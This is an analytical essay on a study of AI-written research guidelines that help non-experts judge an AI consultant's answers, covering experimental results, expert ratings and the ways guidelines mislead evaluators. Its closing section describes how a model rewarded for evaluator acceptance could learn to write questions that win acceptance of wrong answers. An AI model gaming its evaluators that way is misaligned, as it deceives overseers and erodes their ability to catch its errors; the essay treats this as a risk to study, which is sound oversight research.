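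Good guidelines would have lowered the bottom row and left the top row alone. These guidelines seem to have made people slightly more doubtful of correct answers but no more doubtful of wrong ones. That kind of doubt lowers an evaluator's overall confidence without helping them find errors. The groups' accuracy on the 12 wrong answers also did not differ significantly.

The evidence for the difference on right answers is modest, because the analysis was exploratory and a p-value of .028 is not strong when researchers run several such tests. The rise in confidence in wrong answers is better supported, since it appeared in both groups and both rounds.

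### Two waves with different results

The researchers ran the experiment in two rounds, or waves. They had planned for 70 people in the first and 36 in the second. Some dropped out of the first, so 67 people completed it, and the researchers recruited 39 for the second. In each wave, they assigned people at random to the guideline group or the control group. Analysed separately, the waves give different impressions:

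| Measure | Wave 1, guidelines | Wave 1, control | p | Wave 2, guidelines | Wave 2, control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.74 | .027 | 0.75 | 0.74 | .54 |
| Final log-odds on the correct answer | 1.05 | 1.33 | .029 | 1.32 | 1.27 | .83 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.92 | 1.19 | .018 | 1.15 | 1.13 | .87 |

People with guidelines did significantly worse than people without them on all three measures in wave 1, but about as well in wave 2. The researchers had not planned to analyse the waves separately, so these results are exploratory.

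Between the waves, the researchers changed the pay and instructions because they were dissatisfied with both:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | $17.50 per problem | $17.50 per problem, plus $20 for studying the instructions |
| Bonus | $100 for explaining one's reasoning on every problem | $15 for each correct answer, on 45 of the problems |
| Written reasoning | Optional | Required |
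| Start of the 20-minute timer | Before reading the problem | After reading the problem, the answer and any guidelines |
| Research beyond 20 minutes | Instructions said to stop when the timer went off | Allowed |
| Finishing early | Use the remaining time to check claims in the consultant's answer | Allowed to stop |

Someone who judged all 45 problems correctly would have earned an accuracy bonus of $675 on top of $840. The researchers suggest that the new pay and the freedom to spend more time may have encouraged more thorough research in both groups, which could have hidden any harm from the guidelines.

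The control group's results do not fit this explanation very well, because more thorough research in wave 2 should have improved them too. The group's accuracy stayed at 0.74, and its gain fell slightly, from 1.19 to 1.13. Almost all of the change came from the guideline group. Few people in wave 2 used the extra time. The bonus may also have given people less reason to look for errors than it appears, because someone who accepted every answer without research could expect to earn it on about three quarters of the problems.

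The timer might explain why only the guideline group improved. In wave 1, it ran while people read the guidelines, which left less time for research. In wave 2, people started it after reading them. But reading six short questions probably takes about a minute, which hardly seems enough to explain the whole difference.

Participants in the two waves may also have used the guidelines differently. Those in wave 2 had a financial reason to be right, so they may have skipped unhelpful guidelines, whereas those in wave 1 may have worked through the list out of duty. Having to write down their reasoning could have had the same effect. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the researchers made all the changes at once. They also didn't assign people to waves at random, so the people in wave 2 may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

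The difference between the waves could also be due to chance. A significant result in one wave and a nonsignificant result in the other do not establish that the waves differ. That requires a direct comparison, which the researchers do not report. If the groups were of equal size, the printed means and standard deviations imply that the effect of guidelines on the gain was about 0.29 better in wave 2, with a standard error of about 0.20. A change of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence that the effect on accuracy changed is somewhat stronger, but it probably still falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

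Wave 2 was also small, with about 20 people in each group. Its results are compatible with guidelines causing a loss of 2 points, as in wave 1, or a gain of about 4. Wave 2 is therefore not enough evidence that paying for accuracy makes guidelines safe, nor is wave 1 enough evidence that guidelines are generally harmful. The pooled result is the better estimate, and the researchers had planned to rely on it.

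### Ten people who never saw the answer

The researchers also recruited ten people to judge the same problems using only web search, without the consultant's answer or any guidelines. This group was not part of the random assignment or the original plan, and Recchia and colleagues left it out of the conference version they published in March 2026.

These ten people got 73 percent of the problems right on average, about the same as the two main groups. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 in the control group and 6 in the guideline group. Two of them scored 89.6 and 87.5 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Another two scored 50 and 58.3 percent, lower than 98 percent of participants.

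With so few people, the average is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 64 to 82 percent, so working alone could be considerably better or worse than working with the consultant's answer.

The two high scores are harder to dismiss. If all 116 people had been equally likely to come out on top, the chance that the best two would both be among these ten would be less than 1 percent. However, we only thought to calculate this after seeing who came out on top, and the ten may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. The two scores do show that a person using only the web could do much better on these problems than the consultant.

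The best scorer lost the equivalent of five problems out of 48. Even if all five were among the 12 that the consultant got wrong, this person scored seven out of 12 on them, while someone who always accepted the consultant's answer would have scored zero. Seven is only one more than coin-flipping would give on average, but that is the minimum, and the real score may be much higher. The researchers report only overall accuracy for the unaided group, so we don't know how its members did on those 12 problems, which would have been the most useful comparison. If most of them had answered those problems correctly, that would have been good evidence that seeing the consultant's answer first misled the other groups.

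The wide spread may be a sign of how the consultant's answer affects scores. The answer could pull weak researchers who follow it up towards 75 percent, and strong researchers who trust it too much down towards the same figure. This would explain why the main groups had fewer very low scores and no very high ones, though ten people are too few to be sure.

### Every group against the deference baseline

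None of the groups did better on average than the deference baseline of 75 percent:

| Who judged | Accuracy | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who always accepts the answer | 75% | 36 |
| Control group, both waves | 74% | 35.5 |
| Guideline group, both waves | 73% | 35.0 |
| Guideline group, wave 1 | 72% | 34.6 |
| Guideline group, wave 2 | 75% | 36.0 |
| Unaided group | 73% | 35.0 |
| Best unaided person | 90% | 43 |

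The guideline group's better result in wave 2 only matched the baseline. After 16 hours of research each, people in both main groups did not judge more answers correctly than they would have by accepting every answer immediately.

Participants may still have caught some errors while wrongly rejecting about as many right answers. The control group's average could come from someone who wrongly rejected one right answer in ten and caught about one error in four, or from someone who hardly ever disagreed with the consultant.

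If each person in the control group had independently had a 74 percent chance of getting each problem right, luck alone would have spread their scores by about 6 points. The actual spread was 4 points, which suggests that people tended to get the same problems right and the same ones wrong. This would happen if most people followed the same adviser, but problems that were easy or hard for everyone would have a similar effect.

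People with both the consultant's answer and the web did no better than people with only the web. The consultant alone was right 75 percent of the time and unaided research 73 percent of the time, and two verdicts of such similar quality don't help much when they conflict. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 39 percent of problems, and the consultant would be right in slightly more than half of those cases. An evaluator who knew nothing else would do best to side with the consultant every time, and would then be right 75 percent of the time, the same as the consultant alone.

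To do better, the evaluator has to recognise when their own research is more reliable than the consultant. A statute that clearly settles a contract case is a good reason to overrule the consultant, but a vague impression from several websites is not. A guideline can help only if it leads the evaluator to evidence strong enough to justify overruling the consultant.

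## How experts review guidelines

The guidelines in the experiment failed to help, which would be unsurprising if they rarely pointed to decisive evidence. To check this, Recchia and colleagues had experts in the four fields judge the questions, but only for the 12 problems that the consultant got wrong.

For each problem, an expert received the original question, the consultant's wrong answer and the six guidelines. The expert then marked the guidelines that seemed likely to lead a non-expert's research "in a direction that would help them determine the correct answer". We can call the marked guidelines useful.

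The researchers hid the model's priority labels from the experts. They don't give a reason, but an expert who saw "high priority" beside a question might have been more likely to approve it. Hiding the labels makes any agreement between them and the experts' judgments stronger evidence that the model could identify which of its questions mattered.

This works only if the researchers also removed the short reason that followed each label, and they don't say whether they did. In the funeral example, the model justified both high-priority labels by calling the point "critical", which would have revealed the label.

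### Two useful questions in five

The researchers print the ratings problem by problem. Added up by field, they come to the following (the totals and percentages are arithmetic from the printed figures):

| Field | Useful, all guidelines | Useful, high priority | Useful, medium or low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 of 18 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 5 |
| Evidence law | 8 of 18 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
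| Contract law | 6 of 18 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Lojban | 4 of 18 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| All fields | 28 of 72 (39%) | 22 of 43 (51%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |

In the conference version, Recchia and colleagues report 55 percent for the high-priority questions instead of 51. The higher figure matches the average of the 12 problems' percentages, in which a problem with two high-priority questions counts as much as one with five.

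Each problem had between one and four useful guidelines. Four problems had only one: two in Lojban, one in contract law and one in evidence law. An evaluator who divided 20 minutes equally among a problem's six guidelines would spend about eight minutes on useful ones on average, but only a little over three minutes if just one was useful.

Twelve problems are a small sample. If we treat them as drawn from a larger set of similar problems, the 95 percent interval for the share of useful guidelines runs from about 27 to 51 percent.

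The differences between fields are even less certain, because each field had only three problems. The experts also differed from field to field, so the surgery expert may have been more generous than the Lojban expert. Still, Lojban could plausibly have come last because the two translations in each problem are nearly identical, so most questions a model could generate would have the same answer for both. In a surgery problem, questions about the diagnosis, the standard treatment and its risks might all bear on the choice.

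### What the priority labels added

Experts judged questions useful more than twice as often when the model had marked them high priority. They judged 22 of the high-priority questions useful. If the model had picked the same number from each list at random, the average would have been about 16, and a rough calculation puts the chance of reaching 22 or more at less than 1 percent.

The model also marked 22 of the 28 useful questions as high priority, including at least one in every problem. Four of the problems had only one useful question. The model could therefore identify some of the useful questions even in problems that it had answered wrongly.

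The model labeled too many questions high priority, 43 of the 72 in total. In Lojban, it labeled 12 of 18, and experts approved three of those. An evaluator who followed only the high-priority questions would have had about 40 percent fewer to research, but nearly half of the remaining questions would still have been ones that experts did not expect to help.

### The chance of meeting a useful question

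Few people could research all six questions properly in 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues note that many were not straightforward and would have taken a long time to research thoroughly. An evaluator might more realistically research three, spending nearly seven minutes on each.

Suppose that one of the six questions is useful and the evaluator picks three at random. The useful question is equally likely to be among the three they follow or the three they skip, so they meet it half the time. More generally, there are 20 ways to choose three questions from six. If *k* of the six are useful, the chance of meeting at least one is

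1 − (ways to choose three from the other 6 − *k*) / 20.

| Useful questions in the list | Problems | Chance of meeting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 4 | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% |

The chance averages 78 percent over the 12 problems. It rises to about 93 percent if the evaluator picks high-priority questions first and turns to the others only when fewer than three are high-priority.

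An evaluator who used the labels in this way would therefore have come across a useful question on about 11 of the 12 wrong answers. Yet the guideline group was not significantly more accurate than the control group on those problems. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the guidelines' middling quality contributed to this. They are probably right, since poor questions waste time, but a shortage of useful questions seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. We don't know how many questions participants followed or in what order, but if they made even moderate use of the lists, they should have come across useful questions often.

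Perhaps the control group asked the same questions without being told to, like the participant who searched for *klaku* and *krixa* together. The experts judged whether a question would help a non-expert's research, not whether the non-expert would have thought of it anyway, so they could rate a list highly even if it added nothing.

The experts may also have been too optimistic about how much the questions would help non-experts. An expert who knows the correct answer can see how a question leads to it. If a question asks about the signs of a disease, a surgeon may notice at once that the patient lacks the one sign that matters. A non-expert who looks up the same signs may notice that the patient has four of the five and wrongly conclude that the consultant's diagnosis was right. The surgeon could reasonably call the question useful even though it misled the non-expert.

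### What the ratings leave out

Nobody rated the guidelines for the 36 problems that the consultant got right, although participants spent three quarters of their research time on those. This gap matters because the guideline group's disadvantage seemed to come from right answers, in which they gained less confidence than the control group did. The guidelines' questions may have made participants doubt sound reasoning, or just distracted them. Without expert ratings of these guidelines, we can't tell which.

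The experts also had no way to separate harmless questions from harmful ones. The 44 guidelines they did not consider useful could include idle questions, which only waste the evaluator's time, and misleading ones, which make a wrong conclusion more likely. Asking about a phrase that appears in both translations is idle. Asking how surgeons treat a disease that the patient doesn't have could be misleading, because the search would return plenty of accurate information that fits the consultant's mistake. A better filter would solve most of the problem if all 44 were idle, but some lists might have been worse than no list if a quarter were misleading.

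Recchia and colleagues connect the ratings to participants' results only through participants' written comments. They do not report whether the guideline group did better on problems that had a larger number of useful questions. A natural check would be to subtract the control group's accuracy from the guideline group's on each of the 12 problems and see whether the difference grows with the number of useful questions. Comparing fields would also help. If the quality of the questions limited participants' results, the guidelines should have helped more in surgery than in Lojban.

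The researchers have published their data, so someone else may be able to run this check. But with only 12 problems, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the check could detect a strong relationship but would probably miss a moderate one.

Each problem's ratings also seem to depend on one person's opinion. The conference version describes sending each problem to "a domain expert", and neither version reports a second rating or a measure of agreement.

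### How often experts disagree

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, gives an idea of how much a second opinion might change. It presents five datasets of correct and flawed solutions to hard problems, with notes on where the errors are. One dataset, CELS, covers contract law, evidence law, Lojban and surgery, the same fields as the guideline experiment.

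CELS contains 452 arguments written by two OpenAI models, half defending the right answer to a question and half the wrong one. At least two experts reviewed each argument sentence by sentence, almost always independently. They flagged any sentence that seemed illogical, false, true but misleading, or seriously wrong in some other way, and explained the problem.

Sometimes exactly one of the experts objected to a sentence:

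| Field | Experts per sentence | Sentences | Only one expert objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 3 | 268 | 45 (17%) |
| Evidence law | 3 | 254 | 58 (23%) |
| Lojban | 2 | 1,938 | 308 (16%) |
| Surgery | 2 | 2,383 | 479 (20%) |

The law figures understate the disagreement because the researchers counted a sentence as flawed when two of the three lawyers objected to it, even though the third saw nothing wrong with it.

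Two people who both approve of most sentences will often agree by chance, which kappa takes into account:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. In surgery, the two experts agreed on 80 percent of sentences. If both objected equally often, chance alone would produce 54 percent agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.56. The same calculation for Lojban gives about 0.65. The surgery figure is slightly flattering, because on five questions one expert was allowed to see the other's conclusions.

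Rating a guideline is probably harder than rating a sentence, since the expert must predict what another person will do with it. Even if experts disagreed about guidelines only as often as they did about Lojban and surgery sentences, a second expert would have disputed about 11 to 15 of the 72 ratings. The overall figure of 39 percent might not change much, because some changes would cancel out. A second opinion could matter more for the four problems with only one useful question. If the second expert rejected that question and approved none of the others, the list would contain nothing useful.

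To judge whether a question leads towards the consultant's error, an expert also needs to know what the error is. In law, *FindTheFlaws* found that a single expert agreed with the reference labels on whether a sentence was flawed about 90 percent of the time, but gave a matching account of the flaw for only 59 percent of the flawed sentences. The corresponding figure for a single Lojban expert was 87 percent. A Claude model decided whether two accounts matched, so its mistakes may explain some of the gap in law. But if lawyers can agree that a sentence is wrong and still disagree about why, they may also disagree about which question would expose the problem.

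Experts can disagree about the correct answer too. The second Lojban reviewer objected to 18 of the 48 Lojban questions in CELS, arguing that both options broke a rule of the language. The first reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking such rules makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were still clearly better. The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (2026) counts 120 of the 192 Lojban arguments as reliable, which is the number left after removing the arguments about those 18 questions. The disputed questions tested grammar, while the guideline experiment used translation problems, which may be less open to dispute.

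### A stronger review

A better review would let experts label guidelines as useful, idle or misleading, and would define those labels carefully, which researchers often fail to do. In *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024) collected 227 sets of instructions that researchers had given to people rating computer-generated text. The instructions came from papers presented at three language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022, and 77 percent of them had defects. Instructions written by GPT-3.5-Turbo were defective less often, but more than half still had defects.

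They sorted the defects into eight types:

- ethical issues, such as ignoring privacy
- unconscious bias towards certain results
- an ambiguous definition of the task
- unclear rating criteria
- no advice on edge cases
- assumed prior knowledge
- inflexible or needlessly complex instructions
- other defects

Ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings were the most common problems. The standard that Recchia and colleagues report for their guideline review has both. It doesn't specify how likely a question must be to help, or whether it must help without the other questions. In the funeral sentence, for example, looking up *krixa* without *klaku* can lead to the wrong translation. An expert could therefore fairly call the question about *krixa* useful as part of the list but misleading if followed alone. The instructions should specify whether experts judge a question as part of the list, on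 its own, or both ways.

Experts should also record a reason for each label. A question might be idle because it concerns something both options share, which calls for a better filter, or because a non-expert could not understand the answer, which might only require simpler wording. Human reviewers of the Chinese reading questions in *You Really Didn't Get That?* had a separate category for questions they could repair, and a guideline review could do the same. For instance, the question about *krixa* would be safer if it asked whether the word means weeping or shouting.

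There is some evidence that a list of possible faults helps experts notice them. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists to sort errors in models' answers about research papers into 20 patterns. They then observed ten other scientists judging answers about their own papers. The scientists found errors of correctness and completeness without help, but the list appeared to help them notice problems they had missed, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The study was small and qualitative, so it does not establish how large the benefit is.

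Labels made for other kinds of questions can't simply replace these. For example, the hand labels in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* are for questions that challenge an argument, and a non-expert may not be able to research those questions online.

At least two experts should rate each guideline independently, with a third to settle disagreements. Ruan and colleagues used this arrangement with four trained college students and reached an average kappa of 0.72 on the published instructions and 0.74 on the generated ones. However, they checked each day's work and returned batches that fell below 80 percent accuracy. The students may therefore have agreed because they learned to apply the categories as the researchers do. Agreement between experts who had no such correction would be a stronger result. Reviewers should calculate kappa before anyone discusses or corrects the ratings.

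It should also mix right and wrong answers without marking them. Experts will often recognise a wrong answer anyway, but if every answer is wrong, they soon know to look for questions that expose an error. Expecting wrong answers can affect judgment. In another *FindTheFlaws* dataset, clinicians reviewed a model's answers to 319 difficult medical questions. For the last 170, the researchers told them that the model got only 20 percent of the set right. One clinician, who reviewed every question, agreed with the model 69 percent of the time before the warning and 58 percent after it. Agreement among the other clinicians stayed at about 54 percent. The warning may not have caused the change, since the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, but mixing the answers would avoid the problem.

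Finally, researchers need to compare the ratings with what non-experts do. The most direct method would be to give each person one randomly chosen guideline and compare their final judgments with those of people who researched the same problem without it. If 30 percent of people reject a wrong answer unaided and a useful question raises this to 50 percent, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

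Doing this separately for all 72 guidelines would take nearly 6,500 research sessions, not counting the people without guidelines. At the $17.50 per problem that Recchia and colleagues paid, it would cost more than $110,000. It would be much cheaper to pool the guidelines by label and test whether the questions experts call useful help people more than the ones they call idle. A few hundred sessions spread over many problems might be enough. They would show whether expert ratings are a reasonable substitute for testing guidelines on the people who use them, though not whether any particular question works.

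## How a guideline leads an evaluator to the wrong conclusion

An evaluator can follow a list of guidelines carefully and become more confident in a wrong answer. Participants in the guideline experiment described this when Recchia and colleagues asked them to summarise their reasoning on each problem. One person, apparently working on a surgery problem, used every guideline and learned a good deal about the patient's condition. The AI's answer was wrong, but they found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and wrote that they could have given it 100 percent.

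Another participant researched each guideline to see whether the findings agreed with the consultant, reasoning that "if one didnt align with AI then it could be a wrong answer". All the findings agreed, but that answer was also wrong.

The researchers picked these summaries as particularly clear examples and don't report how many people wrote something similar. They do say a common theme was that people became more confident when their research turned up nothing against the answer.

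Guidelines can lead an evaluator to the wrong conclusion in several ways, which need different remedies. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on research guidelines, so the support for them comes from reasoning and from evidence on related tasks.

### Checks that a wrong answer would pass

Looking for a finding that disagrees with the consultant is sensible, since a failed check is a reason to doubt the answer. But a successful check is good evidence only if it would probably have failed had the answer been wrong. Both translations share the opening phrase of the funeral sentence, so checking that phrase gives no evidence about which translation is right.

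Suppose an evaluator is 75 percent sure that the consultant's answer is correct and has time for one check. The evaluator could do a routine check, on a fact that is nearly always true whichever option is correct, or a diagnostic check, on a fact that the choice depends on.

| Check (invented figures) | Succeeds if the answer is right | Succeeds if the answer is wrong | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
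|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% | 76% | 60% |
| Diagnostic | 90% | 20% | 93% | 27% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on the answer by the ratio

(chance of the finding if the answer is right) / (chance of the finding if it is wrong).

A belief of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. Success on the routine check multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the belief only to 76 percent. Failure on the diagnostic check multiplies the original odds by 0.10/0.80, or one eighth, which lowers the belief to 27 percent.

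An evaluator who doesn't realise how easily a wrong answer passes the routine check might treat a pass as three-to-one evidence that the answer is right. One pass would then raise their confidence from 75 to 90 percent. Six passes in a row, if the checks were independent, should raise it from 75 to only about 81 percent, but this evaluator would end up more than 99.9 percent sure.

The routine check can't improve the verdict either. The evaluator's belief that the answer is right stays above 50 percent whether the check succeeds or fails, so the evaluator should always accept the answer and will be right in 75 percent of cases. Rejecting the answer whenever the routine check failed would lower accuracy to about 74 percent, because it would reject more right answers than wrong ones. Following the diagnostic check would raise accuracy to 87.5 percent.

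The wave 1 instruction to spend leftover time checking the consultant's claims may have encouraged routine checks. But it can't fully explain why people grew more confident in wrong answers, because that also happened in wave 2, which didn't include the instruction.

One remedy is to change the prompt. It could require the model to write down, for each question, what the evaluator should expect to find if (A) is correct and what they should expect if (B) is correct, and to drop the question if the two are the same. This would have removed the question about the opening phrase. Showing evaluators both expected findings might also help, because a non-expert may not recognise evidence against the consultant. However, the expected findings are also claims by the model and may be mistaken.

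Models may not write such questions well without help. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found that all 11 language models they tested favoured tests that would confirm their current guess. Reducing this tendency made the models better at discovering rules, but the researchers left question answering to future work. A 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that models often failed to falsify subtly wrong solutions to programming problems that they could solve from scratch. Likewise, a model writing a guideline might be able to answer a contract problem but still not find the question that exposes someone else's mistake.

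Advising people to look for contrary evidence may not be enough to reduce confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether working with an AI system, or getting guidance on how to prompt it, would reduce the bias. Neither made a significant difference, though the findings are preliminary.

### Questions that assume the mistake

A question can also assume that the error the evaluator needs to find is correct. In another invented case, a patient has fever, jaundice and pain in the upper right abdomen. The consultant diagnoses an inflamed gallbladder and recommends removing it. The patient actually has an infected bile duct, which doctors usually need to drain first.

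A guideline might be "How soon should surgeons remove an inflamed gallbladder?" The evaluator will find reliable medical pages that recommend early surgery, and they will all seem to support the consultant even though none of them is about this patient's illness. A better question would be "Which conditions cause fever, jaundice and pain in the upper right abdomen, and how do their treatments differ?"

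This kind of question does more harm than a routine check because it gives the evaluator a reason to stop thinking about the diagnosis. This may have happened to the person who learned so much about the patient's condition. It may also have happened to a participant working on an evidence law problem, who decided that a statement was admissible because it met several exceptions to the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements in court. The researchers don't print the guidelines for either problem, so we can't tell whether the error came from the questions or from the participants.

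The obvious remedy is to have the model write its questions from only the problem and the two options, without seeing the consultant's answer. It could not then take the gallbladder diagnosis from the consultant, but it would also be unable to ask about particular steps in the consultant's argument. This would matter very little for some problems, such as the one where the difference between *klaku* and *krixa* is visible in the options themselves.

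However, the same model might well repeat the mistake. Recchia and colleagues gave each problem to gpt-4-0613 five times and used the majority answer to judge whether the model was right, so on the 12 problems it got wrong, it gave the wrong answer at least three times out of five. A fresh copy of the model that worked through the gallbladder case would probably reach the same diagnosis and write much the same questions. Hiding the answer would help most if a different model also wrote the questions. A simple experiment could test which change matters more by having the same model and a different model each write questions with and without the answer.

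The evaluator could also do research before seeing the answer. A 2022 review by Bertrand and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, lists delaying a system's prediction among the proposed ways to reduce confirmation bias. In the guideline experiment, people gave a first rating before they saw the answer, but they hadn't done any research yet and mostly had nothing to base it on. An evaluator might instead research the problem for 15 minutes, record a verdict, and then spend five minutes comparing it with the consultant's reasoning.

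Delaying the consultant's answer makes sense only if the guideline questions are written without it. A question about when to remove an inflamed gallbladder, for example, already reveals the consultant's opinion to the evaluator.

The ten people who used only web search, including the study's two best scorers, come closest to testing this remedy. But they never saw the consultant's answer, so we don't know whether it would have changed their verdicts.

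### A decisive question that is missing or ranked low

A list of six sound questions can still mislead an evaluator if it leaves out the one that decides the case. Suppose a contract case depends on whether a promise had to be in writing, and no question on the list covers this. The evaluator may research all six questions and find accurate information that fits the consultant's answer. If they take the list for a complete test, they will think the answer has passed it.

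We can't say how often this happened. The experts found at least one useful question on every list, but a question only had to point research in a helpful direction to count as useful. Recchia and colleagues did not ask them which question would have settled the problem. An expert reviewer could write down that question before opening the model's list, then check whether the list includes it. This would also let researchers compare different authors or prompts without using evaluators.

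Poor ranking seems to have been a smaller problem, since the model marked at least one useful question on every list as high priority.

Removing bad questions can't restore a missing one, so a different model should write the questions. The second model doesn't have to be better than the first, which answers the objection that a better model could simply judge the answer itself. Two models with the same overall accuracy may have different gaps in their knowledge, and one without a gap about written promises can write questions about them even if it gets other cases wrong. Several models could each write a few questions, but the combined list would be longer unless something else shortened it.

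The list could also change during the research. An evaluator who has found nothing decisive after ten minutes could tell the model what they have learned so far and ask what is still unexplained.

### Searches that lead to poor sources

Even a good question can mislead an evaluator if the search brings up bad pages. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on whether searching online helps people recognise false news. People in the United States read popular recent articles and rated each as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the study treated their most common rating as correct.

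In two of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to search online or not. In the other three, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the share of ratings that called an article true:

| Study | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, new articles | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2, new articles | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
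| 3, study 2's articles months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4, new articles on COVID-19 | Same people, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5, new articles, with Google results recorded | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every study. In study 2, 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false or misleading. The before-and-after studies can't fully separate the effect of searching from the effect of judging the article a second time, but the two randomised studies don't have this weakness.

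Search results seem to be part of the reason. In study 5, a browser plug-in recorded what Google returned. When people searched about a false article, 38 percent saw at least one unreliable news source, compared with 15 percent for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom unreliable sites made up at least a tenth of the results, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites.

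This last comparison isn't randomized, because people's own search terms affect what they see. People who saw only very reliable sources were about as likely to believe a false article as people who hadn't searched. Reliable sources seem to have prevented the harm from searching, but they didn't seem to help people spot the falsehood.

The wording of a search made a large difference to whether it returned an unreliable source. About 9 percent of queries consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77 percent of these returned an unreliable source, compared with 21 percent of other queries. After the researchers removed the original article from the results, the gap was still 57 percent to 18 percent. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches with "engineered" before "famine", 63 percent returned an unreliable source, compared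 with none of the searches for "famine" without it.

Aslett and colleagues explain this with data voids, which are topics or phrases for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Trustworthy outlets don't write about an engineered famine, so searching for that phrase leads to sites that repeat the claim.

The fact-checkers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.42. When the researchers kept only the articles whose verdict would have been the same if any one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect stayed in the same direction but was no longer significant in two of four studies. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023) found the opposite effect among 104 people who watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. But they seem to have doubted the videos from the start, which may have affected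 what they searched for.

News also differs from law and surgery, where few people publish false material for political reasons. The lesson about wording probably carries over better. Evaluators can use a guideline as a search query, and some will paste it into Google whole. If it contains a phrase that only the consultant would use, or the wrong name for a rule, the results may be the few pages that make the same mistake. This seems most likely for subjects with little material to find, such as Lojban.

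The remedy would be to write questions in neutral terms and name a suitable kind of source, such as a statute, a medical textbook or a dictionary. Guidelines could also encourage lateral reading, which means leaving a site to see what other sources say about it. Aslett and colleagues consider this promising but think it needs more testing. The 106 participants in the guideline experiment each recorded their screens on 48 problems. These recordings, more than 5,000 in total, could show which sources participants relied on and whether those with guidelines found worse ones.

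### Lists that use up time and attention

Recchia and colleagues suggest three possible reasons the guidelines didn't help. The list of questions may have added to people's mental load by dividing their attention between their own thinking and someone else's questions. The questions may have been too weak. Or the topics may have required more background knowledge than a non-expert could acquire in the time, even with guidance.

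The conference version puts more weight on weak questions and missing knowledge, and says that mental load "may have been another factor". It suggests that this load made people follow the guidelines mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer. The person who checked whether each guideline in turn agreed with the consultant fits this description.

A lack of background knowledge could explain why neither group beat the deference baseline. It can't by itself explain why guidelines added nothing, because the control group lacked that knowledge too. For that, we also have to suppose that the guidelines led people to the right material and that people couldn't use it. One participant working on a legal problem understood parts of it but wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". More time might not have solved this, and few people in wave 2 used the extra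 time available to them.

Mental load could distract people from their research or make them defer more to the consultant. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Recchia and colleagues cite, reports that automation bias gets worse under load. But in an exploratory analysis, the results looked more like distraction. If the list had made people more deferential, the guideline group should have moved further than the control group towards the consultant's answers, right or wrong. It moved equally far towards wrong answers and less far towards right ones.

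The experiment can't separate the three explanations, but small changes to it could:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load | Some people get one useful question, others get it in a list of six with the useful one marked | The single question works better |
| Weak questions | Experts write the six questions instead of the model | More people reject wrong answers |
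| Too little background knowledge | People receive the page that answers the decisive question | Many still accept the wrong answer |

We need to mark the useful question in the longer list. Otherwise, people given a single question would have less to read and also know which question matters, so we couldn't tell which difference helped them.

If mental load is the main problem, the simplest fix is a shorter list. The prompt could ask the model for one to three questions. Evaluators could also start with their own research and open the list only when they get stuck, so that it adds to their ideas instead of replacing them.

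Having experts filter the questions would remove weak ones and shorten the list. Keeping only the questions that experts called useful would have left an average of two or three per problem, with eight or nine minutes for each. But filtering makes little sense as a method of oversight, because an expert who can tell which questions lead to the right answer can usually judge the answer directly, without the non-expert. It makes more sense as a research tool. It can show whether good questions help at all before anyone tries to produce them automatically, and the experts' choices could be used to train a model to filter questions when no expert is available.

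### Questions chosen to win acceptance

The bad questions so far have been accidents, since no one trained gpt-4-0613 to get its answers accepted in the guideline experiment. Fabien Roger's stricter version of open consultancy does include such training. The model picks a side and writes a justification, and its reward is the probability an evaluator then gives that the side is correct. If developers applied the same reward to a model that also wrote the guidelines, they would be rewarding it for questions that persuade evaluators to accept its answer.

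The invented checks from earlier show why. Suppose the consultant is right 75 percent of the time and the evaluator accepts its answer if the check succeeds and rejects it if the check fails:

| Question (invented figures) | Answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 94% | 74% |
| Diagnostic check | 73% | 87.5% |

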